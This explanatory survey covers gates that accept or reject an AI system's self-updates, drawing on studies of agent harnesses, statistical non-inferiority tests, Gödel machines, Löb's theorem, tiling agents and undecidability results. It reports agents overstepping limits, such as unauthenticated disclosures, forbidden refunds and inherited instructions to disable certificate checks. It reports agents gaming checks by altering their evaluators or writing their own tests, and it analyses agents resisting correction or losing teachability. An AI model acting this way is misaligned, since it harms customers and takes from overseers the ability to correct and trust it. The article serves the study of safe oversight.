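# Gating AI self-updates on the preservation of safety properties

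## What a gate on self-updates is

A gate on self-updates is a procedure that accepts or rejects an AI system's changes to itself before they take effect. A change might be a new line in the system's instructions, a patch to the software around the model, or a new set of weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). Software teams have tested new code before release for decades, but here the system under test, or a close copy of it, writes the changes and can write them faster than people can read them.

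Such loops already run on commercial platforms. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) describe one they built at the company Uniphore to repair its agents, which are language models that call tools and act on business records. The loop reads an agent's logs, classifies the failures, and drafts a fix. Some kinds of fix go live with only an automated check's approval.

The *incumbent* is the version now in use, and the *candidate* is the proposed version. The *proposer* is whatever generates candidates, often the incumbent itself. The *checker* is the part of the gate that tests some property. It can be a test suite, a program that verifies proofs, or a second model acting as judge.

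### The loop, and what a mistake does to it

Suppose a customer-service agent for an online shop can edit its own *harness* (the prompts, code, tools and orchestration around the model), while its weights stay fixed. Every edit must preserve the rule that the agent never issues a refund before checking the customer's identity.

The rule has real counterparts, such as the retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated service conversations for testing agents. Under that policy, the agent must look up the user by email, or by name and zip code, even when the user has already supplied an ID. Agents do break such rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a customer asked to return a camera and an agent, running under an existing safety filter, disclosed her order without authenticating her. In another test, Claude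 Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a PayPal account although the customer had paid by credit card and the prompt forbade the switch. The identity rule is also awkward to test because it concerns the order of actions, so whether a refund call is allowed depends on what came before it.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides one turn of the loop into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. In the shop, the logs might show customers giving up during the identity check. The proposer then drafts an edit that lets the agent accept an order number as proof of identity. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same test conversations and compares the results. If it accepts the candidate, the candidate becomes the incumbent and produces the logs and proposals for the next turn. Otherwise, nothing changes.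 Rejection can be the usual outcome. *Veritas* (2026), a harness that writes checkers for agent tasks, went through 32 rounds of proposed edits to itself and kept four.

Suppose the gate wrongly accepts the order-number edit, and the next candidate inherits it. The gate's comparison of that candidate with the new incumbent won't reveal the problem, because both skip the proper check on refunds. The logs also fill up with quick, successful refunds, which make the shortcut look like good practice to whatever reads them next.

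*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) demonstrates this kind of inheritance on Hyperagents, a system that rewrites both a task agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. The experimenters trained it on coding tasks in which switching off certificate checks for secure web connections was legitimate. The system turned this into a standing instruction. On ten later tasks that gave no reason to switch the checks off, both evolved agents wrote code that did so. Pu and colleagues report that the fault persisted through further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The loop can also go wrong without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent that begins to offer refunds nobody asked for because its memory links refunds to good ratings.

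Rolling back an update does not undo the update's past effects, such as a refund that the shop has already paid. Wang and Qi found that restoring a saved copy of the old prompt returned an agent to its earlier behaviour, while asking the system to regenerate the old prompt did not. While they were live, three changes admitted by their gate altered the outcome of 17% of test tasks beyond run-to-run noise.

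### What an update can change

Prompts and memories are the easiest to change and to restore. Edits to harness code can have more effect than prompt edits, which depend on the model's response, because code can open or close a route to the refund tool whatever the model does. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), a test of how agents adapt as their tools and skills change, covers established methods for updating memory, prompts and code. Changes to weights are harder to inspect. Gong, Bi and colleagues point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) that what a model learns may spread across its parameters and affect behaviour in situations very unlike the training examples, so a reviewer can't read the change line by line.

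The training procedure sits above these and shapes every later version. Updates that look alike can have different kinds of effects. Pu and colleagues describe three edits to a coding agent. An instruction to run tests before submitting a patch changes how the agent does its task. A prompt that picks which past attempts to train on changes how later versions learn. Replacing the method that revises this selection rule changes how the system improves from then on. The first two edits are each a few lines of text, but a gate that treated them alike for that reason would badly misjudge the second.

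Wang and Qi base a policy on such differences. Their platform lets prompt, tool and skill edits go live without human approval if the old version is saved and the checker's reliability has been measured. Weight updates need human approval because the only available checker is a learned judge, and they had seen that kind of judge fail silently. They tested only prompt edits and derived the policy for tools, skills and weights from their definitions.

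Finally, an update might change the gate itself. *L3M* (2026), which describes an agent harness with machine-checked guarantees, warns that an agent that can alter its evaluator, or weaken the theorem it has to prove, can raise its score by changing the standard it is judged against. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents wrote their own tests, and their scores on those tests could rise while their performance in deployment fell. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that controls which edits it accepts can keep performing well in the short run while becoming steadily harder for anyone to correct.

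The usual remedy is a *protected layer* that candidates may not change. It holds the evaluator, the test data, and the record of the error budget, which is the total probability of wrong acceptance that the operator allows across all updates. Gong and colleagues would let a coding agent propose new skills but not edit security tests or widen its own permissions, and would leave approval with an authority that the update cannot replace. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends that an edited harness never have broader access to files, networks or processes than its parent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a design in which the model that drafts an edit never sees the evaluation code, runs no tests and cannot apply its own work.

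Protection limits who may change the tests but doesn't ensure that the tests are good. Gong and colleagues warn that a nominally independent checker may share the proposer's blind spots. A frozen test set also becomes outdated as new kinds of failure appear, so someone outside the loop has to keep revising it.

### Better, no worse, and within the limit

"The update passed" can mean that the candidate scores higher than the incumbent (improvement), that it is less safe than the incumbent by at most a stated tolerance (non-inferiority), or that it stays within a fixed safety limit regardless of how the incumbent performs. People confuse these meanings, and the differences matter. Suppose the shop defines improvement as a gain of at least 3 percentage points in resolved requests, tolerates an increase of at most 1 per 1,000 conversations in refunds issued before an identity check, and sets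 the absolute limit for such refunds at zero.

| Version | Requests resolved | Early refunds per 1,000 conversations | Improvement | Non-inferiority on safety | Absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 70% | 2 | – | – | fails |
| Candidate A | 78% | 4 | passes | fails | fails |
| Candidate B | 71% | 2 | fails | passes | fails |
| Candidate C | 64% | 0 | fails | passes | passes |

A gate that checks only resolved requests accepts candidate A, which doubles the rate of early refunds. A gate that requires only non-inferiority accepts B, which is exactly as unsafe as the version it replaces. Only C obeys the rule, though the shop's managers may not like it. If the limit were 5 per 1,000 instead of zero, A would meet it but still fail non-inferiority.

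Non-inferiority has a further weakness when each candidate is compared only with the latest incumbent. Ten updates that each add 1 early refund per 1,000 all pass, and the rate rises from 2 to 12 per 1,000. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore uses two comparators. Its acceptance rule requires $\Delta \ge \delta$ against the incumbent on at least one main objective, and $\Delta \ge -\epsilon$ against a fixed reference version on every protected capability, where $\Delta$ is the candidate's score minus the comparator's. The candidate must also pass mandatory checks, such as those on tool permissions, whatever its task scores. A draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency similarly lists efficacy over placebo, non-inferior efficacy against an existing drug, and non-inferiority of risk profiles as separate aims.

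The right requirement depends partly on what the edit is for. *Sports Agent* (2026), a self-updating system for questions about sports data, requires new behaviour to beat the old by more than the noise in the evaluation, but accepts a simplification as long as it is not meaningfully worse. Accepting such simplifications is sensible when trimming a bloated prompt, but risky for a rule like the identity check, which makes no difference until an impostor turns up.

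The table also assumes that the shop knows the true rates, but in practice it has only estimates from a limited number of test conversations. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show how much the outcome then depends on the wording of the rule. In their example, the candidate's true score is 0.20 below the incumbent's, the tolerance is 0.05, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.10. A gate that releases the candidate unless a test detects harm releases it with probability 0.558. With the same data, a gate that requires evidence that the loss is within tolerance releases it with probability 0.00083. Less careful measurement makes it easier to pass under the "no detected harm" rule.

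Averages can hide the loss entirely. If order-tracking makes up 90% of requests and improves by 2 points, while refunds make up the other 10% and drop by 10 points, the overall score still rises by 0.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore test each predefined slice of the data separately and revert to the exact incumbent if any slice fails. Reverting always satisfies a non-inferiority requirement, because the incumbent cannot be worse than itself, but it does not satisfy an absolute limit that the incumbent already breaks, as the shop's does.

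### Judging the gate

Two terms from logic, *sound* and *complete*, describe a gate's reliability. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) write $J(p)$ for the true score of a program $p$, and $V(p,q)=1$ when the gate approves replacing $p$ with $q$. The gate is sound if it approves only improvements, meaning that $V(p,q)=1$ implies $J(q)>J(p)$ for all $p$ and $q$. It is complete if it approves every improvement, meaning that $J(q)>J(p)$ always implies $V(p,q)=1$. The same definitions work for a safety property. A sound gate accepts only candidates that have the property, and a complete gate accepts every candidate that has it.

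Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. Moser and colleagues observe that a gate that rejects every update is sound, and one that accepts every update is complete. The first would prevent the shop's agent from ever being updated, and the second would filter nothing. So a claim that a gate "never admits an unsafe update" means little unless we also know how many good updates it rejects.

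Real checkers make both kinds of error, each at some rate. Wang and Qi had a language-model judge grade 80 recorded airline-service conversations for which they had trusted verdicts. The judge passed 10% of the failures and rejected 21% of the successes. A checker that approved everything would pass all 42 failures and still be right about nearly half of the conversations, so Wang and Qi score checkers with a correlation measure that gives any constant answer a zero.

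Reducing the number of harmful edits a gate accepts tends to increase the number of good edits it rejects, and vice versa. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested gates on an agent whose harness contained several overlapping safeguards against misusing other people's passwords. A lax gate kept any edit that solved more tasks in a batch of 40, while a strict gate required a gain that was statistically significant at the 5% level. The lax gate accepted an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points 96% of the time, and the strict gate accepted it 8% of the time. When an edit deleted a safeguard that another one still backed up, the lax gate accepted it 63% of the time and the strict gate accepted it in 2 cases out of 42. The strict gate's protection therefore came largely from refusing nearly everything. Relaxing it to the 20% level let through 54% of the good edits and 17% of the deletions.

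A gate's errors add up over many updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions. The false-acceptance rates, summed over all updates, must stay finite, so that there is some chance of never admitting an unsafe change. The acceptance rates for good updates must sum to infinity, so that improvement never stops. Rejecting every update meets only the first condition, and accepting every update meets only the second.

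The number of test cases a gate needs should also count in judging it. With the simplest bound that Zhang and colleagues use, at a 5% risk of error, a gate needs about 2,400 paired test cases per slice to estimate a difference in scores to within 5 points, and about 60,000 to estimate it to within 1 point. A team that wants a new decision every evening may not have that many.

Designers can keep wrong acceptances rare in two main ways, by requiring a proof or by running a statistical test. A proof-based gate admits a candidate only with a machine-checked proof that the new version meets a *specification*, a precise statement of allowed behaviour. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is the classic example. A proof that the harness code blocks every refund call without an earlier successful identity check would cover all conversations, including those nobody thought to test.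 It assumes that the specification captures what the shop means by checking identity, that the proof describes the code that actually runs, and that the customer database returns the right person. A statistical gate can handle weights and qualities that are hard to define precisely, such as helpfulness, but it supports only claims about rates. If 3,000 test conversations contain no refund before a successful identity check, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still about 1 in 1,000. The test also assumes that the conversations are fresh, resemble future ones and are scored correctly. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that allots a shrinking share of a fixed error budget to each proposed edit and makes no update when the evidence is unclear. It leaves open whether the guarantee still holds if the proposer learns to exploit the test,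 or if an edit changes the conditions under which the gate judges it.

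## Proofs by a system about its own successor

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed the Gödel machine to search for proofs that changes to its own code would be improvements, and to make a change only when it finds such a proof. Two later systems, the Statistical Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine, replace the proof with statistical tests and benchmark scores, respectively.

### The Gödel machine

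The machine starts with two pieces of software, and it may rewrite both. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. What counts as better depends on a utility function $u$, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's internal state, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the environment's responses.

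The proof searcher works from axioms stored in the machine's own code. Some specify how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what resources each operation uses, which inputs count as reward, the utility function, and the initial contents of memory. Others cover arithmetic, probability, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The initial contents of memory include the code itself, which isn't circular because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

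A rewrite then takes four steps:

1. The searcher runs many short programs that build proofs. Their instructions can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid inference or a direct reading of the machine's memory, so an invalid step can't get in.
2. One of these programs writes a candidate, the *switch program*, into memory.
3. A checking routine looks at the last line of the current proof to see whether it is a *target theorem*. A target theorem states that, at a stated time $t_1$, setting a particular bit to 1 (run the switch program) has higher utility than leaving it at 0 (carry on as before):

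$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (bit = 1), Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (bit = 0), Env(t_1)]$$

4. If $t_1$ has not yet passed, the routine sets the bit and hands control to the switch program. That program may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and the checking routine.

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* states that running the switch program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. It holds for any formal utility function, provided the axioms are consistent. Leaving the bit at 0 means continuing the search, so the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. The machine therefore won't take a small gain now if waiting would yield higher utility. In a relaxed version, $\ge$ replaces $>$, and the machine accepts any rewrite that provably does no worse than waiting.

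The conclusion requires a stronger assumption than consistency, because consistent axioms can still be false, for example if they misdescribe the hardware. The machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful, and run it.

The theorem also covers only utility. If the shop's utility function counted only resolved requests, a rewrite that drops the identity check could still satisfy the target theorem with a valid proof. To protect the identity rule, the shop would have to write it into $u$ or make it a separate condition that every rewrite must provably meet.

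The machine has to pass over any change it can't prove is an improvement, so this kind of gate misses some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that some useful proofs should be easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine may be worth doing whatever the exact utilities are, because the proof only has to show that making the change has higher utility than not making it.

Rewrites of the proof searcher are harder. Schmidhuber points out that a proof of the target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects. The current system must therefore prove something about a successor that will itself act on proofs, and a theorem of logic limits such proofs.

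### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. A *tiling* agent approves the construction of successors very similar to itself, so the design repeats like a tile.

When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted proofs because small risks accumulate over repeated updates. An independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe per update becomes a 63% chance over a thousand updates. A proof is only as reliable as its axioms, but if those are true, further updates add no further risk of this kind.

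Let $T$ be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Ideally, an agent that reasons in $T$ could prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, meaning that whatever $T$ proves is true. *Löb's theorem* prevents this, because $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ only if it also proves $\varphi$.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ about its own provability, built so that $T$ proves $L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to \varphi)$. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ proves $\Box L \to \varphi$, and because $T$ can verify its own proofs, it also proves $\Box L$. Together these give $\varphi$. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then it proves $\Box L \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $L$. So $T$ proves $L$, and therefore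 $\Box L$ and $\varphi$. A theory that proved $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$ would prove every sentence, including $0=1$.

Now take an incumbent that acts only when it has proved in $T$ that the action achieves a goal $G$, and a successor that follows the same rule. By reading the successor's code, the incumbent can prove that, for every action $a$,

$$\text{successor does } a \;\to\; \Box(\text{successor does } a \to G).$$

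To approve the successor, the incumbent needs the same statement without the box, namely that if the successor does $a$, then $G$. Removing the box requires $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and by Löb's theorem $T$ proves this only for statements $\varphi$ it can already prove. The incumbent would therefore have to work through the successor's possible actions one by one, and if it could do that, it would have little need for a successor.

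*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simpler case. A machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved the statement the machine must establish before acting. The machine still can't act until it fetches the proof and checks every line, even though it can already infer that the proof will pass.

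A gate can admit an update that arrives with a complete proof, because checking a finite proof does not require general trust in $T$. The obstacle arises when the incumbent must give blanket approval to a successor that will approve actions and updates of its own.

### Ways round the obstacle

The incumbent could use a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T+1$ be $T$ together with the claim that whatever $T$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T+1$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T$. That successor can approve only an agent that reasons in a weaker theory than $T$, so each version can prove less than the one before it. A chain that starts from $T+100$ ends after 100 updates. A chain that starts from an infinite level also ends, because every descending sequence of such levels is finite.

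Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built two infinite chains of theories. In one, each theory accepts the next theory's proofs under a condition that holds at every step, although no theory in the chain can prove that it always holds. The drawback is that, with ordinary arithmetic as the base, the first theory proves that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes.

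The other chain uses *parametric polymorphism*. It adds to the theory a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom that if $\kappa > 0$ and the theory proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ holds with $\kappa - 1$ in place of $\kappa$. When the successor proves that an action is safe for $\kappa$ steps, the incumbent may conclude that it is safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps. All versions use the same theory, so successors don't need weaker ones. The theory is consistent because the new axiom holds trivially when $\kappa = 0$, and a proof by induction extends this to every larger value. Reasoning outside the theory, we can take $\kappa$ to be as large as we like, but no version can prove within it even that $\kappa > 0$, so every approval depends on an unknown number. It isn't clear what that number would represent in a working agent.

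Weaver changes what an agent needs in order to act. His theory has a predicate for *assertible*, meaning roughly that a perfect rational justification exists. If a statement is true, it is assertible, but the theory has no rule for inferring that an assertible statement is true. This is enough for the theory to prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if a statement permits an agent to do something, the statement's assertibility permits it too, so the machine can act on its assistant's report.

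A successor that acts by itself needs more than this. Weaver lets the incumbent act on a proof that success is assertible $\kappa_1$ times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). The successor needs a proof with $\kappa_2 = \kappa_1 - 1$ layers, and each later version needs one layer fewer than the last, without end. An ordinary whole number would eventually reach zero, so the layer counts are nonstandard numbers, and no version ever proves outright that it will succeed. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and thinks the problem as posed is unlikely to have a standard solution.

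He also suggests, more simply, letting the second agent think but not act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean placing part of the code off limits, such as a proof checker that no version may alter. The proposer can change freely because it must submit a full proof each time, and the incumbent never has to prove that its successor reasons correctly. The shop could run such a checker on proofs that no refund call precedes a successful identity check. People would still have to rely on their own mathematical judgement to trust the checker's theory. They would also have to replace the checker themselves whenever a later version needed a stronger theory or a better description of the world to justify an update.

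For engineering purposes, separating a proposer from a fixed verifier seems the best of these options, since it gives up only the verifier's ability to improve itself. But it depends on arguments that stay valid when more information comes in. Proofs do, while estimates of expected utility can reverse. In the discussion of the tiling paper, Yudkowsky concluded that the separation won't work for agents that maximise expected utility. A proposer could submit a correct calculation that leaves out a fact that would reverse the result.

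### Tiling with probabilities

The 2013 paper left open how a probabilistic agent should decide whether to modify itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give some first results in *Understanding Trust*. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they study what an agent prefers instead of what it can prove. They say that an earlier version of an agent trusts a later version if it does not prefer to modify that later version.

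Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which selects the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. In the simpler theorem, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, both policies have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The authors understandably find this unsatisfying. The agent has fixed all its later choices in advance, so it never has to trust a version of itself whose decisions it can't foresee.

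A second theorem lets the agent decide one situation at a time without knowing its future choices, but it needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change the response to exactly one observation and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also judge the value of its future best action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They think future work can relax the limit on modifications but not remove it, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time and so can't learn about such changes from experience.

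A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the assumption about knowing future values. It proves that the agent's estimation errors add up across the steps of the argument without amplifying one another, and that under certain conditions they average out to zero as the agent learns. It still limits each modification to one changed response.

These theorems give conditions under which an agent has no reason to tamper with itself, but they don't describe a gate. Under those conditions, the agent may still make changes to which it is indifferent. The theorems are also far removed from any system in use.

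### When an agent keeps its goals

A common argument holds that a capable agent will protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) tested this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use next. They found that whether the agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

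Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to change its utility function to one that always returns the maximum. A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it types the command. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function but predicts its later moves as if its policy could never change. It is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function but predicts what its modified self would actually do. It foresees that it would play worse chess if its utility were always at the maximum, so it does not type the command.

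For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent adopts later also chooses optimally by the original utility function. The designers don't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes such as speeding up its code. The theorem doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins.

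It also assumes that the original utility function is the right one. If the designers made a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist correction. If the agent is supposed to learn its values over time, it may rewrite itself into an agent that no longer learns, because further learning looks like a loss by its present values. Goal preservation therefore conflicts with openness to correction, and a proof that a successor will keep its goals could also be a sign that it will be hard to correct.

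Everitt and colleagues also assume perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this slightly. Their agent starts with a policy whose expected utility is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible, where utility one step later counts for only $\gamma < 1$ times as much. With utility between 0 and 1 per step, the expected loss in future utility, measured from step $t$, can reach

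$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so the agent can plan a large loss far in the future and still be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum today. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the most the agent could ever obtain is 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound on the loss is about 0.27 after 100 steps and reaches 100 after about 690 steps, by which point the agent may have lost everything.

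This is a worst case, though Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes within a factor of $\gamma$ of it. By contrast, errors in the agent's utility function, beliefs about the world or discount rate don't compound. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, whether or not it can modify itself.

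The model leaves out any way for people to correct the agent, which is a major omission for gating self-updates. Tětek and colleagues also prove that whenever the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum measured from the present moment, returning to its original policy would gain at most $\varepsilon$. A gate would therefore stop the losses from compounding if it re-established that margin at every update, but not if it checked only the first version.

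### Updates to the checker or to the capacity to learn

An update can also make a system harder to teach without changing its behaviour or goals. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines whether an agent can still learn reliably from limited data if it modifies itself only when it has a formal proof that the edit raises its immediate utility.

Whether a self-modifying agent can be guaranteed to learn from a finite sample depends on all the prediction rules it could reach through edits it would accept. The *VC dimension* of this set is the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. The paper's main theorem states that the guarantee exists, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this dimension is finite. In one example, an agent classifies points on a line with polynomials and raises their degree whenever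 doing so increases its utility. Each increase can look like progress on the data at hand, but without a cap on the degree, no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee that the agent's next rule will work on new data.

So a proof of higher utility doesn't prevent this loss. A Gödel machine that counted future learning in its utility function might avoid it, but it would have to prove that each edit preserved enough of that learning. Wang and colleagues show that an agent will actually destroy its ability to learn only under the stronger assumption that its utility function rewards capacity for its own sake. The theorem about the limit doesn't need that assumption.

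One proposed gate accepts a candidate only if it reduces error on held-out data by a set margin and all its possible prediction rules lie within a family of bounded size fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least some amount $\tau$, which limits the number of edits the gate can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable error is 10% and $\tau$ is 2 points, that limit is ten.

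*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, by the same authors, applies this idea to safety. It argues that every accepted edit should preserve *teachability*, the capacity to take in corrections and generalise from them. An agent might lose teachability by discarding concepts that its task doesn't need, such as consent, by giving less and less weight to human feedback, or by adopting a rule that rejects any edit that would make it easier to steer.

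Their evidence for this is weak. They trained one small classifier up to a fixed limit and let another continue past it. The two had nearly the same accuracy, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When both received the same batch of corrections, accuracy on held-out corrections rose by 0.50 points in the first and 0.44 in the second. That difference fits the argument, but it is only 0.06 points, and the reported spread around each figure is more than 0.3 points.

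The test is still useful for a gate. The shop could use a fixed number of examples to teach each candidate a new rule, such as requiring a manager's approval for refunds to gift cards. It would then check whether the candidate applies the rule to other cases, and reject any candidate that learns much worse than a fixed reference version. Ordinary tests of the identity rule would not reveal a decline in the ability to learn new rules.

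This protection disappears if an update can rewrite the gate. Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only while the gate stays fixed or every change to it preserves the same cap. A second gate could guard the first, but it would need guarding too, and they don't claim to have solved this regress. If the replacement gate will accept later edits based on proofs, showing that it will respect the cap runs into the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem again. Most of the remedies listed in *Agentic Safety* are protected layers, such as monitors that the agent can't rewrite, hardware limits and outside approval.

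## What no automatic gate can decide

A proof-based gate like the Gödel machine's misses any improvement it can't prove. Moser and colleagues proved that if the candidates can be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate can always reach a verdict while accepting every real improvement and nothing else. They wrote their main proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

### A candidate that defeats the gate

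Moser and colleagues treat the gate as a program $V$ that takes an incumbent $p$ and a candidate $q$ and always halts, outputting 1 to approve the candidate or 0 to reject it. They define a program's true score $J$ as 1 if the program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and as 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

Let the incumbent $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. The candidate $q$ runs the gate on the pair $(p, q)$ and then makes the verdict wrong:

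$$\varphi_q(0) = 1 - V(p,q)$$

Here $\varphi_q(0)$ is the output of $q$ on the input 0. There are two cases:

- If the gate approves $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and $J(q) = 0$. The gate has accepted a program that is no better than the incumbent, so it isn't sound.
- If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and $J(q) = 1$. The gate has refused a real improvement, so it isn't complete.

The candidate always produces an output because $V$ always halts. Every automatic gate is therefore wrong about the candidate built from its own code.

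*Kleene's recursion theorem*, a standard result about computation, shows that the definition of $q$ isn't circular, even though it refers to $q$. A mechanical procedure $f$ can turn any program $e$ into a program $f(e)$ that runs $V(p,e)$ and outputs the opposite of the verdict. The theorem guarantees that some program $q$ behaves exactly like $f(q)$.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as some program scores higher than another. The candidate behaves like the lower-scoring program if approved and like the higher-scoring one if rejected. Such scores include the success rate on a set of tasks and the average reward in a simulated shop.

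Much of this follows from *Rice's theorem*, which dates from the 1950s. Under the theorem, if some programs have a certain property of behaviour, such as ever issuing a refund, and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. (A property of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "refund", is easy to decide.) Once the incumbent is fixed, whether a candidate outscores it is a property of the candidate's behaviour, so the theorem already rules out a perfect gate.

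Moser and colleagues acknowledge this. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that runs the gate inside itself in order to defeat it, and they present this as a formal counterpart of gaming an evaluator. The comparison is loose, because a real proposer can game the gate just by learning what it misses, without running it inside a candidate.

### Other kinds of gate

No gate can judge every candidate correctly, and Moser and colleagues prove that a more limited task is impossible too. No search procedure can go through the proposer's candidates and return a real improvement whenever the list contains one, even if the procedure can read the proposer's code.

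They construct a proposer whose first candidate $q$ runs the search procedure on that same proposer. $q$ outputs 0 if the search returns $q$, and 1 otherwise. Every later candidate is a copy of the incumbent. If the search returns $q$, it has therefore picked a program no better than the incumbent. If it returns anything else, or reports that it found nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

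No gate that flips coins can always halt and give the right verdict with probability at least 2/3 on every pair, even though a candidate can't predict a random verdict. Suppose such a gate existed. On each pair, it could use only finitely many sequences of coin flips before halting. An ordinary program could run through them all, calculate the exact probability of approval, and approve if this is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which cannot exist. The argument also covers a language model that samples its verdicts, as long as it always halts. It concerns a single decision, whereas *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* deals with errors that add up over many updates.

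Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The secrecy also doesn't last, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts or from any comments and scores it returns. Giving the gate memory doesn't help, because in any state of its memory it acts as a fixed gate, and some candidate defeats that gate. Dividing the work among several AI agents doesn't help either, because a single program could simulate the whole group.

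### What a time limit restores

Guarantees become possible again if the gate scores only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Let $J_T(p) = 1$ if program $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and $J_T(p) = 0$ otherwise. Suppose the proposer submits at most $B$ candidates and has a limited time to generate each one. The gate can then run the incumbent and every candidate for up to $T$ steps and return the first candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. This procedure always halts. Any program it returns improves the bounded score, and it returns one whenever the list contains an improvement. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts.

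The self-referential candidate fails here because it runs out of time. To judge $q$, the gate simulates it for up to $T$ steps. To produce an output, $q$ must first run the whole gate, including that simulation, which takes more than $T$ steps. So $q$ produces no output within the limit, its bounded score is 0, and the gate rejects it. If $q$ kept running, it would finish running the gate, get the rejection, and output 1, making it a true improvement. The gate therefore rejects a true improvement even though it computes the bounded score correctly.

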